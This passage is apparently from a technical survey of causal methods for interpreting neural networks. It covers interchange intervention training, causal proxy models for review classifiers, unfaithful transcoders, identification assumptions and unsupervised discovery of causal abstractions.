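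Without swaps, there is no reason to expect such a match. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, an ordinary distilled version with half as many layers. The circuit for the names task had collapsed so completely that the student favoured the wrong name on average. A circuit for comparing years survived, but its most important contribution had moved from layer 9 to layer 4. The paper's explanation is that a mechanism survives if its steps fit into the student's fewer layers. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) instead pairs particular attention heads in a student and a teacher, using Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

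### Matching known effects

Experts sometimes can't supply a whole algorithm but know how one input should affect the output. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting body mass index. If the training data contain only fit runners who eat a lot, a network may learn that eating more makes people thinner, and its predictions will then be wrong for people who eat a lot and don't run. An expert knows that eating more calories should raise the predicted index.

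Their method, CREDO, adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

total error = prediction error + λ × average of max(0, |∂f/∂xᵢ − g′(xᵢ)| − ε)

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the network's output f with respect to input xᵢ, g′ is the slope the expert expects, and ε is a tolerance. Matching slopes is convenient because experts more often know the shape of an effect than its exact size. They may know that it should be zero, always increase, or follow a U-shaped curve. If they give only the shape, the researchers choose the exact curve that leads to the best accuracy on held-out data.

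This penalty controls an input's direct effect, which is its effect when the other inputs are held fixed. Controlling the total effect also requires equations for how the other inputs change when that input changes. For the bank's loan rule, the direct slope for salary is 1 and the total slope is 2.5.

On a dataset of car models, ordinary training produced a network in which a bigger engine improved fuel economy. With CREDO, a bigger engine reduced it, as it should, and accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.3%. With a lot of noise added to the test inputs, CREDO's accuracy was 80% and the ordinary network's was 68%, though with little noise the ordinary network did slightly better. On Boston house prices, accuracy fell more, from 88.2% to 85.3%. On both datasets, CREDO's learned effects were much closer to the intended curves, as expected, since training penalised the distance from those curves.

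Kancheti and colleagues also used the method to predict whether defendants would reoffend, requiring that race have no direct effect. The average error in the effect of being African American fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Deleting race from the inputs would remove its direct effect entirely, but neither approach prevents the network from relying on other inputs that race influences, such as a record of arrests. Preventing that would mean penalizing the total effect, which requires a causal model of how race affects the other inputs.

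### Building networks with known mechanisms

Researchers who develop methods for finding mechanisms rarely know which mechanism a method should find in a trained network. Interchange intervention training offers a way to make networks whose mechanism is known, but it swaps only the designated neurons, so the others can also contribute to the output.

Suppose the high-level model computes V = 3x and outputs V + 2, while the network has three neurons, a = 3x, b = x and c = −x, and outputs a + b + c + 2. The researcher designates a to hold V. If we copy a from a run on input 4 into a run on input 1, the output is 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which matches the high-level model's output under the same change to V. The network passes every test of this kind. But if we copy b instead, the output changes from 5 to 8, although b is not supposed to affect it.

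Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, close this gap with strict interchange intervention training. It also swaps parts of the network that have no role in the high-level model, and penalises any departure from the correct answer to the base input:

Σ error[correct answer to a, N(a, with L′ taken from a′)]

where L′ is an undesignated part. They started from a compiler called Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled networks follow a known algorithm, but most of their weights are zero, so they are poor substitutes for trained ones. Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to follow the compiled ones, until every swap on a validation set succeeded, for both designated and undesignated parts. The finished collection has 86 small networks, including one for a simplified version of the names circuit.

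Without the strict penalty, the designated parts still behaved perfectly, but swapping undesignated parts often changed the answer. With the penalty, these swaps hardly ever changed it, but setting the undesignated parts to zero could still have an effect. Swapping a part that always adds the same amount changes nothing, because the swap replaces that amount with itself, but removing the part can break the network.

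Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a set of parts to keep. The two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on circuits that people had identified by hand. The training may have influenced the new result. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were unusually small in these networks, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Failure on these networks is a bad sign for a method, but success is weaker evidence that it would work on a large language model, because each network performs just one simple task.

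Researchers now use such networks for several purposes:

- Mueller and colleagues trained one for the names task in their 2025 benchmark, so that they could count how many connections a method correctly identifies. It has only six layers, but training took 70 hours on a single H100 processor.
- *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses strict training to make networks of very different sizes that follow the same program, as a test for methods that compare mechanisms.
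- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) asks AI agents to explain 84 circuits whose 163 parts have known roles.
- Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train one network to recognise the circuits in others. They tried strict training on 30 further programs and kept only the eight whose networks passed their checks, so the method is far from automatic.

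### When the causal model is wrong

Outside such test cases, the researcher has to supply a causal model of a real problem. If that model is wrong, training imposes its errors on the network. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, warn of this problem and give an example of it.

They wanted to predict the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes from 30 minutes to two hours after breakfast. Their causal model was a body simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials of insulin treatments. Their network has 13 modules, one for each of the simulator's variables, such as the glucose in the stomach or the insulin in the liver.

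The simulator calculates these variables step by step through time, while the network calculates the result directly. To fit one to the other, the researchers removed the time steps, which left two loops, each with a pair of variables that affect each other. They then deleted terms to break the loops. Glucose moves back and forth between the blood and the tissues, so they knew the model they imposed was wrong in this respect.

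Interchange intervention training reduced the average error at every time point when this simplified simulator supplied both the training signal and the correct answers. However, the results of separate runs overlapped, and there were too few runs to test whether the difference was significant. With the original simulator, none of the four network designs the researchers tried improved on every measure at every time point. All the patients were simulated, so it's unclear whether any of the networks would help real patients.

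The error on swaps was highest for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin, so the researchers could see where the network had trouble following the simulator. But a low error would show only that the network agreed with the simulator, not that the simulator modeled people accurately.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tries to avoid supplying a causal model. His system disables or alters its own parts, observes the results, and learns to predict the effects of interventions it hasn't tried. Raising the number of experiments on pairs of parts from 4 to 56 reduced its average error from 0.034 to 0.015. The system reliably identified parts that could replace each other, but not parts that work only in combination. It learns a table of effects rather than an algorithm that people can read.

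### Explaining a different network

Even if the causal model is correct, training changes the network, so the result is not evidence about how the original worked. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows how large the change can be. It describes further training that concentrates the circuit behind one of GPT-2's behaviours. On the names task, interchange accuracy for an intermediate variable rose from 64.5% to 93% after this training, while accuracy for the output of the name-copying heads stayed at 99.5%. Someone who examined only the retrained model would greatly overestimate how well the published algorithm describes the intermediate steps of the original GPT-2.

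This matters less if the retrained network replaces the original. A bank that trained a network to follow a stated rule, and then used that network to make its decisions, could explain a refusal by citing the rule. It would still have to check that swaps succeed on applications unlike those in training, and that no part of the network outside the designated ones affects the decision.

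## Training a stand-in to predict counterfactual outputs

Interchange intervention training can also help explain a network that has to stay unchanged. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a copy of such a network, which they call a causal proxy model. The copy learns to reproduce the original's output for a text and to predict what that output would have been if one concept in the text had been different.

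Researchers tested causal proxy models on CEBaB's edited restaurant reviews. The methods Abraham and colleagues had compared did not use the nearly 10,000 edited reviews in the training set. These models learn from those edits, so nobody has to edit a new review to explain its rating.

### Two ways to specify a change

Take the review of the lobster and the rude waiter again. When a worker makes the waiter friendly, the original classifier's probabilities for one to five stars change from (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) to (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The stand-in starts with the original's weights, and part of its training keeps its ordinary output close to the original's:

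L_mimic = error[N(x), P(x)]

N is the original model, P is the stand-in, and x is the review. The error is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, which is lowest when the outputs agree.

In the token version, the researchers invent a new token t for each possible change, such as "service becomes positive", and add it to the end of the review. With x̃ for the edited review, the second part of the training is

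L_token = error[N(x̃), P(x followed by t)]

The stand-in therefore receives the review with the rude waiter plus the token, and training moves its output towards (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6). To explain a new review, one adds the token, runs the stand-in and subtracts the original model's output for the unedited text. If the stand-in's output for the lobster review is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the estimated effect is (0, −0.1, 0, −0.3, +0.4). The measured effect is (0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.3, +0.5), so the L2 error is 0.14.

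The hidden-unit version has no such tokens. For BERT, the researchers took the 768 numbers that layer 10 computes at the first position and assigned 192 to each of the four concepts. Suppose another review reads "Cold pizza, but a lovely server". They run the stand-in on both reviews and copy the 192 service numbers from the pizza review into the run on the lobster review:

L_swap = error[N(x̃), P(x, with H taken from s)]

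H is the group of service numbers and s is the pizza review. The target is still the original model's output for the lobster review with a friendly waiter. The stand-in receives information about the change only through the swap, so it has to learn to store information about service in those numbers. If they also encoded the cold pizza, the predicted rating would be too low and training would penalise the error. Another term, L_probe, trains a small classifier to predict each concept from its own group of numbers.

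The token version minimises L_mimic + 3 × L_token, and the hidden-unit version minimises L_mimic + L_probe + 3 × L_swap.

Few datasets contain edited texts, so Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with another diner's real review that had the same labels except for one concept. This gave 74,574 training pairs, compared with 19,684 from the workers' edits.

### How well the stand-ins predict

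These are the errors in explaining BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Counterfactual texts | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method on each measure | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Rewrite by GPT-3 | Sampled | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Token version | Sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Hidden-unit version | Sampled | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Rewrite by GPT-3 | Workers' edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
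| Token version | Workers' edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-unit version | Workers' edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the counterfactual training, not to the extra text, because adding the workers' edits to S-Learner's data only reduced its L2 error from 0.74 to 0.73. This comparison is weak, since S-Learner reduces every review to four labels however many reviews it has. They also test a more informative baseline, which averages the change in BERT's output over all the training pairs for a given edit and predicts that average for every review. It uses the same pairs as the stand-ins, but its error was 0.80, so the stand-ins must be adapting their predictions to the individual review.

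The swaps were essential to the hidden-unit version. Removing L_swap raised its error with workers' edits from 0.45 to 0.79, whereas removing L_probe raised it only to 0.47.

Part of the advantage of training on workers' edits may come from learning the workers' habits. If workers who make a waiter friendly also tend to make the rest of the review more cheerful, the stand-in will learn to predict the effect of both changes, and this will improve its score on the test edits. *LIBERTy* raised the same concern about language models that rewrite reviews. The stand-ins trained on sampled reviews can't learn these habits, but they still beat the earlier methods.

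GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI, rewrote each test review, and the researchers ran the original classifier on the result. When the prompt contained six of the workers' edits, GPT-3 matched the stand-ins on BERT and beat them on the LSTM, with an L2 error of 0.49 against 0.52 and 0.54. It did much worse when the prompt contained sampled pairs. One of these pairs consisted of "food was decent but not great" and a rave review of a fish restaurant, so GPT-3 learned from the examples to write a new review instead of editing the old one.

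Wu and colleagues conclude that their method handles poor counterfactuals better. This was an advantage over GPT-3, but later models hardly need examples. Gat and colleagues found that ChatGPT edited reviews almost as well without examples as with them. The remaining advantage is that a stand-in doesn't have to call a large language model for each explanation, although those calls were already fairly cheap in 2022, at about $50 for 4,000 rewrites.

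### Which words affect each concept

In the hidden-unit version, each concept has a known place, so one can ask which words affect the rating through that place. Wu and colleagues adapted Integrated Gradients to count only the part of the output's slope that passes through one concept's units:

slope through H = ∂P/∂H × ∂H/∂x

Wu and colleagues tried this on a review that complained of loud music and tasteless decorations but praised the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. Through the noise units, "loud" had the strongest negative influence on the rating. Through the service units, "friendly" and "waiter" had the strongest positive influence. "Delicious" also had a positive influence through the service units, although it described the pasta. The original BERT showed no such contrasts between concepts, and neither did a copy trained with probes but without swaps. They suggest developers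 could use mistakes like the one about "delicious" to find faults in a model.

These results come from a copy trained with swaps but without the probe term. In the complete version, the total score through the food units was −0.88, which would mean that the delicious pasta counted against the restaurant. A single review can't show which version is more reliable, but the attributions need checking.

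The researchers also tried to remove the influence of food by swapping in units from reviews that don't mention it. The correlation between the food labels and the predicted ratings fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed too. The food units may also carry other concepts. But the other correlations could change even if the units were perfectly separate, because restaurants with good food often have good service, so service will correlate less with the rating once food no longer affects it.

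### Replacing the original

Wu and colleagues propose replacing the original model with the stand-in, since it rates reviews about as well. The usual measure is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each star rating and then averages over the five ratings. BERT scored 0.70 and its stand-ins scored between 0.67 and 0.70.

Most of the stand-ins also predicted their own responses to the edited reviews better than they predicted BERT's. After training on workers' edits, the L2 error fell from 0.45 to 0.42 for the token version and to 0.38 for the hidden-unit version. With sampled reviews, the hidden-unit version's error fell from 0.60 to 0.52, but the token version didn't improve. Its scores on all three distances, for all four classifiers, were the same as when it predicted the original classifiers' responses.

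Replacement has a clear benefit for the hidden-unit version. The stand-in computes its service units whenever it rates a review, so swapping them intervenes on the network that makes the decision. Ordinary reviews don't contain the token version's extra tokens, and its training doesn't require it to predict a counterfactual rating by the same steps it uses to rate a real review. Its predictions may accurately forecast its behaviour, but they don't show how it reaches a rating.

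Two classifiers with similar macro-F1 scores can still rate the same review differently, so past decisions still need an explanation of the original classifier. The stand-in can also be less accurate. For the LSTM, the token version's macro-F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.54 after training on workers' edits. Even the best self-explanations of BERT's stand-ins are rough. Their error of 0.38 is more than half the size of the friendly waiter's effect in the example, though noise in the edits accounts for some of it. Replacing the original therefore seems most reasonable when the system is not yet in use and the stand-in is the hidden-unit version.

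### The same output by other means

A stand-in can match the original's outputs without sharing its mechanism, much as two sorting programs can produce the same list in different ways. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example with transcoders, simplified replacements for a network's layers. The original layer takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. Olah trained a transcoder to do the same with as few active units as possible, on data in which 5% of the inputs were the list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

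The transcoder learned a special unit that detects this list and produces all three ones together. The transcoder's outputs were nearly right, but the original has no such unit. Slightly changing the first number changes only the first output in the original, whereas the special unit changes the first three. Training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small input changes, as well as the outputs themselves, largely removed the special unit. Olah presents this as a preliminary result on a toy problem.

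*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure, in which the replacement matches the original model's behaviour but turns a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step ones. The usual penalty on active units can encourage this. The paper also presents early evidence of such discrepancies in real language models.

A control experiment by Wu and colleagues supports the objection for causal proxy models. When they made the same swaps in BERT itself, without further training, the L2 error was 0.80 and the cosine distance was 0.86. BERT evidently doesn't represent service in those 192 numbers, so training the stand-in must have put it there. The attributions for "loud" and "friendly" therefore describe the stand-in rather than BERT. BERT may store the same concepts elsewhere or in another form, and a search for directions might find them.

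The error scores measure only how well the stand-in predicts BERT's outputs, so the objection doesn't undermine them. Someone who wants to know how much a friendly waiter would raise BERT's rating can use the stand-in without assuming that the two networks work alike.

Even a faithful stand-in may be hard to understand. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that the model linking an explanation to a prediction should be as simple as possible, since a complex one would itself need interpreting. A causal proxy model for BERT has this problem because it is another BERT model. *DiConStruct* trains a more readable stand-in, which approximates a classifier's predictions and gives its explanations as structural causal models over concepts.

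### Explanations in words

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, used swaps to train a stand-in that writes its explanations. They worked with classifiers that take an image and a text, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns the image and text into a representation c, and a small network called the head, which turns c into a label. The researchers left both parts unchanged and trained an explainer that works in three steps:

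1. Convert c into the first input of GPT-2 small, which then writes an explanation such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".
2. Convert the scores that GPT-2 gave to all the words in its vocabulary back into a list of numbers as long as c.
3. Pass this list to a second head, built like the classifier's own, which predicts the label.

Training minimises the sum of four terms. The first is GPT-2's error in reproducing reference explanations, which people wrote for two of the datasets and GPT-4o wrote for the memes. The second and third are the differences between the two heads' outputs and between their weights. The fourth is the difference between their outputs after an interchange intervention on a random 20% of the neurons in both heads. For example, if the classifier's head outputs (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) after the intervention and the new head outputs (0.36, 0.33, 0.31),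 training moves the new head's output towards the classifier's.

To test the explainer, the researchers altered c until the classifier's label changed, then checked whether the explainer's label changed in the same way. They combined this agreement with the share of cases in which GPT-2's text named a label at all, using a harmonic mean. The table gives the combined score in per cent for VisualBERT, one of the four classifiers:

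| Training | Memes | Does the text follow from the image? | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference explanations only | 39 | 59 | 11 |
| Also matching the classifier's outputs | 41 | 69 | 10 |
| Also matching weights and swaps | 52 | 64 | 40 |

The full training had the highest score in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, but it sometimes gained mainly by making GPT-2 name a label more often. For a classifier based on CLIP, adding the weights and swaps raised the share of memes for which GPT-2 named a label from 6% to 50%, while agreement in those cases fell from 68% to 55%. The researchers added the weights and swaps at the same time, so the results don't show how much the swaps contributed.

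Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier under two strong assumptions, that the two heads are identical and that steps 1 and 2 return c unchanged. They derive the second only for an idealised case with two neurons. Even if both assumptions held, the written explanation could be false. The second head receives GPT-2's scores for every word, and these can carry information that never appears in the sentence. GPT-2 also learned what to write from reasons for the correct answers, without any record of the classifier's reasons.

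The full training generally made the explanations less like the reference ones. Two annotators, who did not see the reference explanations, rated 150 explanations for how well they justified the classifier's label. The average rose from 2.29 out of 5 with training on reference explanations only to 2.49 with the full training, but fluency fell from 3.09 to 2.79.

The classifier answered yes to the question "Is a storm going on?" about one photograph, and the explainer wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a superficial shortcut instead of recognising storm clouds. Running the classifier on a colour version of the photograph would help test this. In another case, the classifier correctly labelled an antisemitic meme as offensive, but the explainer wrote that the meme promoted stereotypes about Muslims. The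 explainer may have invented this reason, or the classifier may have confused the two groups. Changing the group the meme refers to and rerunning the classifier would help distinguish these possibilities.

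## What each explanation assumes

A causal proxy model can predict how BERT's rating would change if the waiter were friendly, but only if somebody first supplies thousands of pairs of reviews. The other methods have requirements of their own:

| Method | What changes | Pearl's level | Known in advance | Data | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | One input, with the others averaged | Intervention | How to fill in the other inputs | Past inputs | Inputs do not cause one another |
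| Recourse | An applicant's circumstances | Counterfactual | Equations linking the inputs | Her data, and records to fit the equations | The equations are right and her circumstances last |
| CausaLM | The representation, by removing a concept | Counterfactual, averaged over texts | Which concepts to preserve | Texts labelled for each concept | The refitted classifier shows what the original relied on |
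| Edited texts | One concept in a text | Counterfactual, approximately | Which concepts to hold fixed | An edit or match for each text | The edit changes nothing else |
| Mediation analysis | The value of one part of the network | Counterfactual | A measure of the behaviour | Matched pairs of prompts | Other parts do not compensate |
| Shared sampling noise | The model or a word, with the same random draws | Counterfactual | How the sampler uses its noise | A text and both models' probabilities | The assumed noise matches the real sampler |
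| Interchange interventions | The representation at one place | Counterfactual | An algorithm for the task | Many pairs of inputs | Each variable has a place to itself |
| Distributed alignment search | Learned directions in a representation | Counterfactual | An algorithm, and where to search | Many pairs, some kept for testing | The network normally uses those directions |
| Interchange intervention training | The weights, until swaps follow the algorithm | Counterfactual, for the new network | An algorithm, and a place for each variable | Training examples and pairs | The algorithm is right about the task |
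| Causal proxy model | A concept's token or units in a copy | Counterfactual, predicted | The concepts that matter | Pairs of texts and the original's outputs | The copy works like the original |

Almost every row reaches the counterfactual level, although counterfactuals are usually the hardest causal claims to establish. Many of these methods reach it easily because we can make the change and rerun the network, as long as the network makes no random draws. Even Joshi and colleagues, who want researchers to keep the levels apart, classify swaps in two ways. In their guide for coding papers, they put the swaps of distributed alignment search at the level of intervention, but in their checklist for authors they put interchange interventions at the counterfactual level. Both classifications can be right, since a statement about one swap on one input is counterfactual and an average over many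 swaps describes the effect of an intervention. A more important difference between the rows is whether the counterfactual concerns the network or the world.

### Questions about one review

Suppose a classifier gives four stars to the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". An attribution score estimates how much the word "rude" contributed to that rating. The score may show that the word lowered the rating, but it does not show what rating the classifier would have given if the waiter had been polite, because the diner would then have written a different sentence.

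The nearest five-star text might differ from the original only in lacking the word "but". That difference would explain the classifier's output, but it wouldn't help the owner. To advise her, we would need a causal model of the restaurant that includes trade-offs, such as how paying for a better waiter might leave less money for lobster.

Analysts use edited texts to estimate what the rating would have been if the waiter had been friendly and the evening otherwise the same. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the rewrite. A causal proxy model estimates the same quantity without a rewrite. CausaLM instead estimates how a classifier built without information about service would rate the review. This indicates how much service matters to the rating, but not how much a friendly waiter would raise it.

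Mediation analysis can show which heads or neurons pass on the change from "rude" to "friendly", but not what they compute. To test what they compute, the analyst has to propose an algorithm, such as judging food, service and ambiance separately and then combining the judgements. She then takes part of the network's representation of a review that praises the server, either all the activations at one location or only their component along a learned direction, and copies it into the network's run on another review. If the ratings change as the algorithm predicts over many pairs of reviews, she can conclude that this part plays the role of the service judgement in reviews like these.

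Interchange intervention training can produce a new classifier that follows the proposed algorithm, but it can't explain the existing rating. Shared sampling noise doesn't apply because the classifier makes no random draws, though it would apply if a language model had written the review.

Kaddour and colleagues note that a causal explanation can take account of the causal structure of the model or of the process that generates the data. These two structures require different knowledge. We need a causal model of diners and restaurants to work out what the diner would have written about a friendly waiter, even if that model exists only in an editor's head. We need only the network to find out what happens when part of a representation changes. But calling that part "service" also requires a mapping from activations to concepts, which a trained network doesn't provide.

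### What a model of the world has to assume

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain the usual assumptions with an online forum that wants to know whether showing a female icon instead of a male one changes how many likes a post gets. To answer this from records, the forum needs three conditions:

1. Ignorability: among posts that are alike in the recorded respects, the choice of icon is unrelated to how many likes a post would get with either icon. This fails if experienced users choose the female icon more often and also write more popular posts, and nobody records experience.
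2. Positivity: every kind of post could have had either icon.
3. Consistency: the treatment has only one version, and one post's icon doesn't affect another's likes. If red and blue female icons have different effects and nobody records the colour, this fails.

Assigning icons by coin toss would guarantee the first two conditions but not the third. Text makes all three harder to meet. A post may contain phrases that almost reveal its author's icon, so there may be no comparable posts with the other icon. If the text is also the only record of the confounders, a language model has to extract all of them, and no test on the data can show that it has.

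Consistency is a problem for edited reviews as well, since a waiter can be friendly in many ways. Even the goal of an edit can be unclear. In the survey's example, an editor changing a text from American to British English should replace "colors" with "colours", but should replace "congress" with "parliament" only if we think the writer's country influences the subject of the text as well as its spelling. Edits can also create new correlations. People asked to rewrite sentences without negation may all adopt some other habit, which a classifier can then use as a shortcut.

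The causal model also determines how to check a classifier for bias. Suppose 50% of patients at one hospital have a condition, compared with 10% at another, and the hospitals write their notes in different styles. A perfect classifier flags 50% and 10% of the notes, so its output varies by hospital even if it ignores style. Because the diagnosis influences the notes, the right check compares the classifier's outputs across hospitals for patients with the same diagnosis. For content moderation, where the text determines the label, Feder and colleagues derive a check that doesn't hold the label fixed. Passing the right check doesn't prove that a classifier ignores style, because they show only that a classifier that ignores it will pass.

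Kaddour and colleagues consider untestable assumptions unavoidable in causal methods, and warn that a more detailed causal model can give a worse answer. For example, suppose the treatment is T = Z + U and the outcome is Y = U, where Z and U are independent and have equal variance. T has no effect on Y, but without data on U, a regression of Y on T gives a slope of 0.5. Controlling for Z as well raises the slope to 1, because all the remaining variation in T then comes from U.

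They also warn that researchers often test such methods on simulations they can tailor to their own method. For edited texts, whether rewriting or matching ranked higher depended on the benchmark.

### Is full control of the network enough?

None of this seems to affect someone who studies only the network. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks are "completely closed and controlled systems", so the usual difficulties with unobserved variables do not arise. A network has no unrecorded variable like the patients' resistance in the drug example. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, and conclude that researchers can hold claims about them to the highest standard of experimental testing.

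This is right about the effect of a particular swap, which researchers can measure directly. According to the 2021 paper, the remaining difficulty is finding high-level regularities among all these numbers. Joshi and colleagues argue that this step needs identification, which means showing that the evidence leaves only one possible mapping from activations to concepts, or else stating which mappings it cannot distinguish. They call such a set of indistinguishable hypotheses an equivalence class.

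Suppose that in all our test reviews, diners who liked the service also wrote in a cheerful tone. We find a direction that changes the rating as a service variable should, but a direction for cheerfulness would do the same. Even complete control of the network wouldn't tell us which we had found, because the confounding is in the reviews we used to name the direction. We need different inputs, such as a cheerful review of a rude waiter. Joshi and colleagues compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

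A similar argument applies to methods that learn features without labels. An autoencoder turns activations x into features r(x) and reconstructs the activations as q(r(x)). If we mix the features with any reversible function and undo the mixing before reconstruction, the error stays the same. A feature that seems to represent speech in one solution could therefore be a blend of speech and music in another that is equally accurate. Sparse autoencoders favour solutions with few active features, but this doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

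One remedy is to train on pairs of texts that differ in varied ways. Under suitable assumptions, this provably recovers the features that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

Joshi and colleagues argue that the problem has practical consequences, citing model edits that fail when someone paraphrases the prompt, probes that fail on new kinds of data, and automatically written feature descriptions that score well even on random structure. These failures show that a good score is not enough, but not that identification would have prevented each failure. Joshi and colleagues concede that even a uniquely recovered feature may play no part in the model's computation. Determining whether it does requires an intervention.

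The paper's pilot study of wording is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding and judged that 53.5% of the claims were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method supported. When seven language models repeated the coding with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding guide also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Some of the gaps between wording and method would disappear if the coding followed the checklist.

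*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers often report a good score instead of explaining why it supports their causal claim. High interchange accuracy, for example, may come from an alignment that the search itself constructed. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined, including Wu and colleagues' study of Alpaca, had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and eight relied wholly or partly on a score instead of stating them.

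One person coded the ten papers, and at least one judgement seems harsh. Lin and Liu record no test in the Alpaca study that could have counted against its assumptions, but Wu and colleagues had run their search on a network with random weights. That control could have shown whether the search constructed the alignment by itself. A larger audit, in which two coders also found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, adds little because the coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear.

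Both papers ask for fuller disclosure. Joshi and colleagues want authors to state:

- the exact quantity they measured;
- the level of their evidence and of their claim;
- the alternatives they have not ruled out;
- the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

Lin and Liu want a paper's abstract to state whether the paper makes a causal claim and what strategy supports it. They want the main text to include a numbered list of assumptions, with what would count against each one and how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the names circuit in GPT-2, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains all the relevant routes and that patching doesn't activate other routes.

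These requests seem reasonable, and they would often make a claim narrower without making it less useful. For the price task, the narrower claim would be that Alpaca's behaviour fits comparison with the two boundaries better than the other algorithms tested, using linear subspaces and starting at the price. The restriction to linear subspaces is essential because, as Sutter and colleagues proved, the equivalence class could include every algorithm that solves the task if any reversible map were allowed.

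How much researchers need to identify also depends on their purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require finding only the right group of directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the directions within it.

### Finding variables without a hypothesis

Interchange interventions test a proposed algorithm, but for a network that predicts how proteins fold, nobody may know which algorithm to propose. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, one can recover the variables of a high-level model from measurements of the network alone.

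They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Suppose neuron 1 influences neurons 4 and 5, neuron 2 influences 5 and 6, and neuron 3 influences all three. Two factors can explain this:

neurons 1 and 3 → factor A → neurons 4 and 5

neurons 2 and 3 → factor B → neurons 5 and 6

We can find the factors because neuron 1 feeds only A and neuron 2 feeds only B, so each shows the pattern of a single factor. Saulus and colleagues call these two neurons anchors. Neuron 3 shows both patterns combined. Each factor also needs an anchor on the output side, here neuron 4 for A and neuron 6 for B. If every factor has both kinds of anchor, the connections between neurons and factors are unique apart from the order of the factors. The factors then form a causal abstraction of the neurons.

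The values of the factors remain partly undetermined. For example, a factor could represent a price or its logarithm if the later neurons compensate for the difference. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, only its scale and zero point are undetermined.

The proof needs no hypothesis about the algorithm, but it assumes that the network's neurons have no hidden common causes and that the researcher knows the number of factors. Anchors may also be rare. In an ordinary fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so a neuron can presumably be an anchor only if we ignore weak connections.

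On artificial data that met the assumptions, learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in the cases where a perfect 1 is theoretically possible. Random mixtures of the true factors scored about 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where Saulus and colleagues report this baseline. They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6 and looked for three factors among the 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for unrelated primes.

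The weak match for 3 could mean that the method missed a variable or that the networks solve the problem in another way. People still had to supply the concepts to compare the factors with. Saulus and colleagues did not test whether changing the discovered factors changes a network's answers as predicted, and they leave this to future work.
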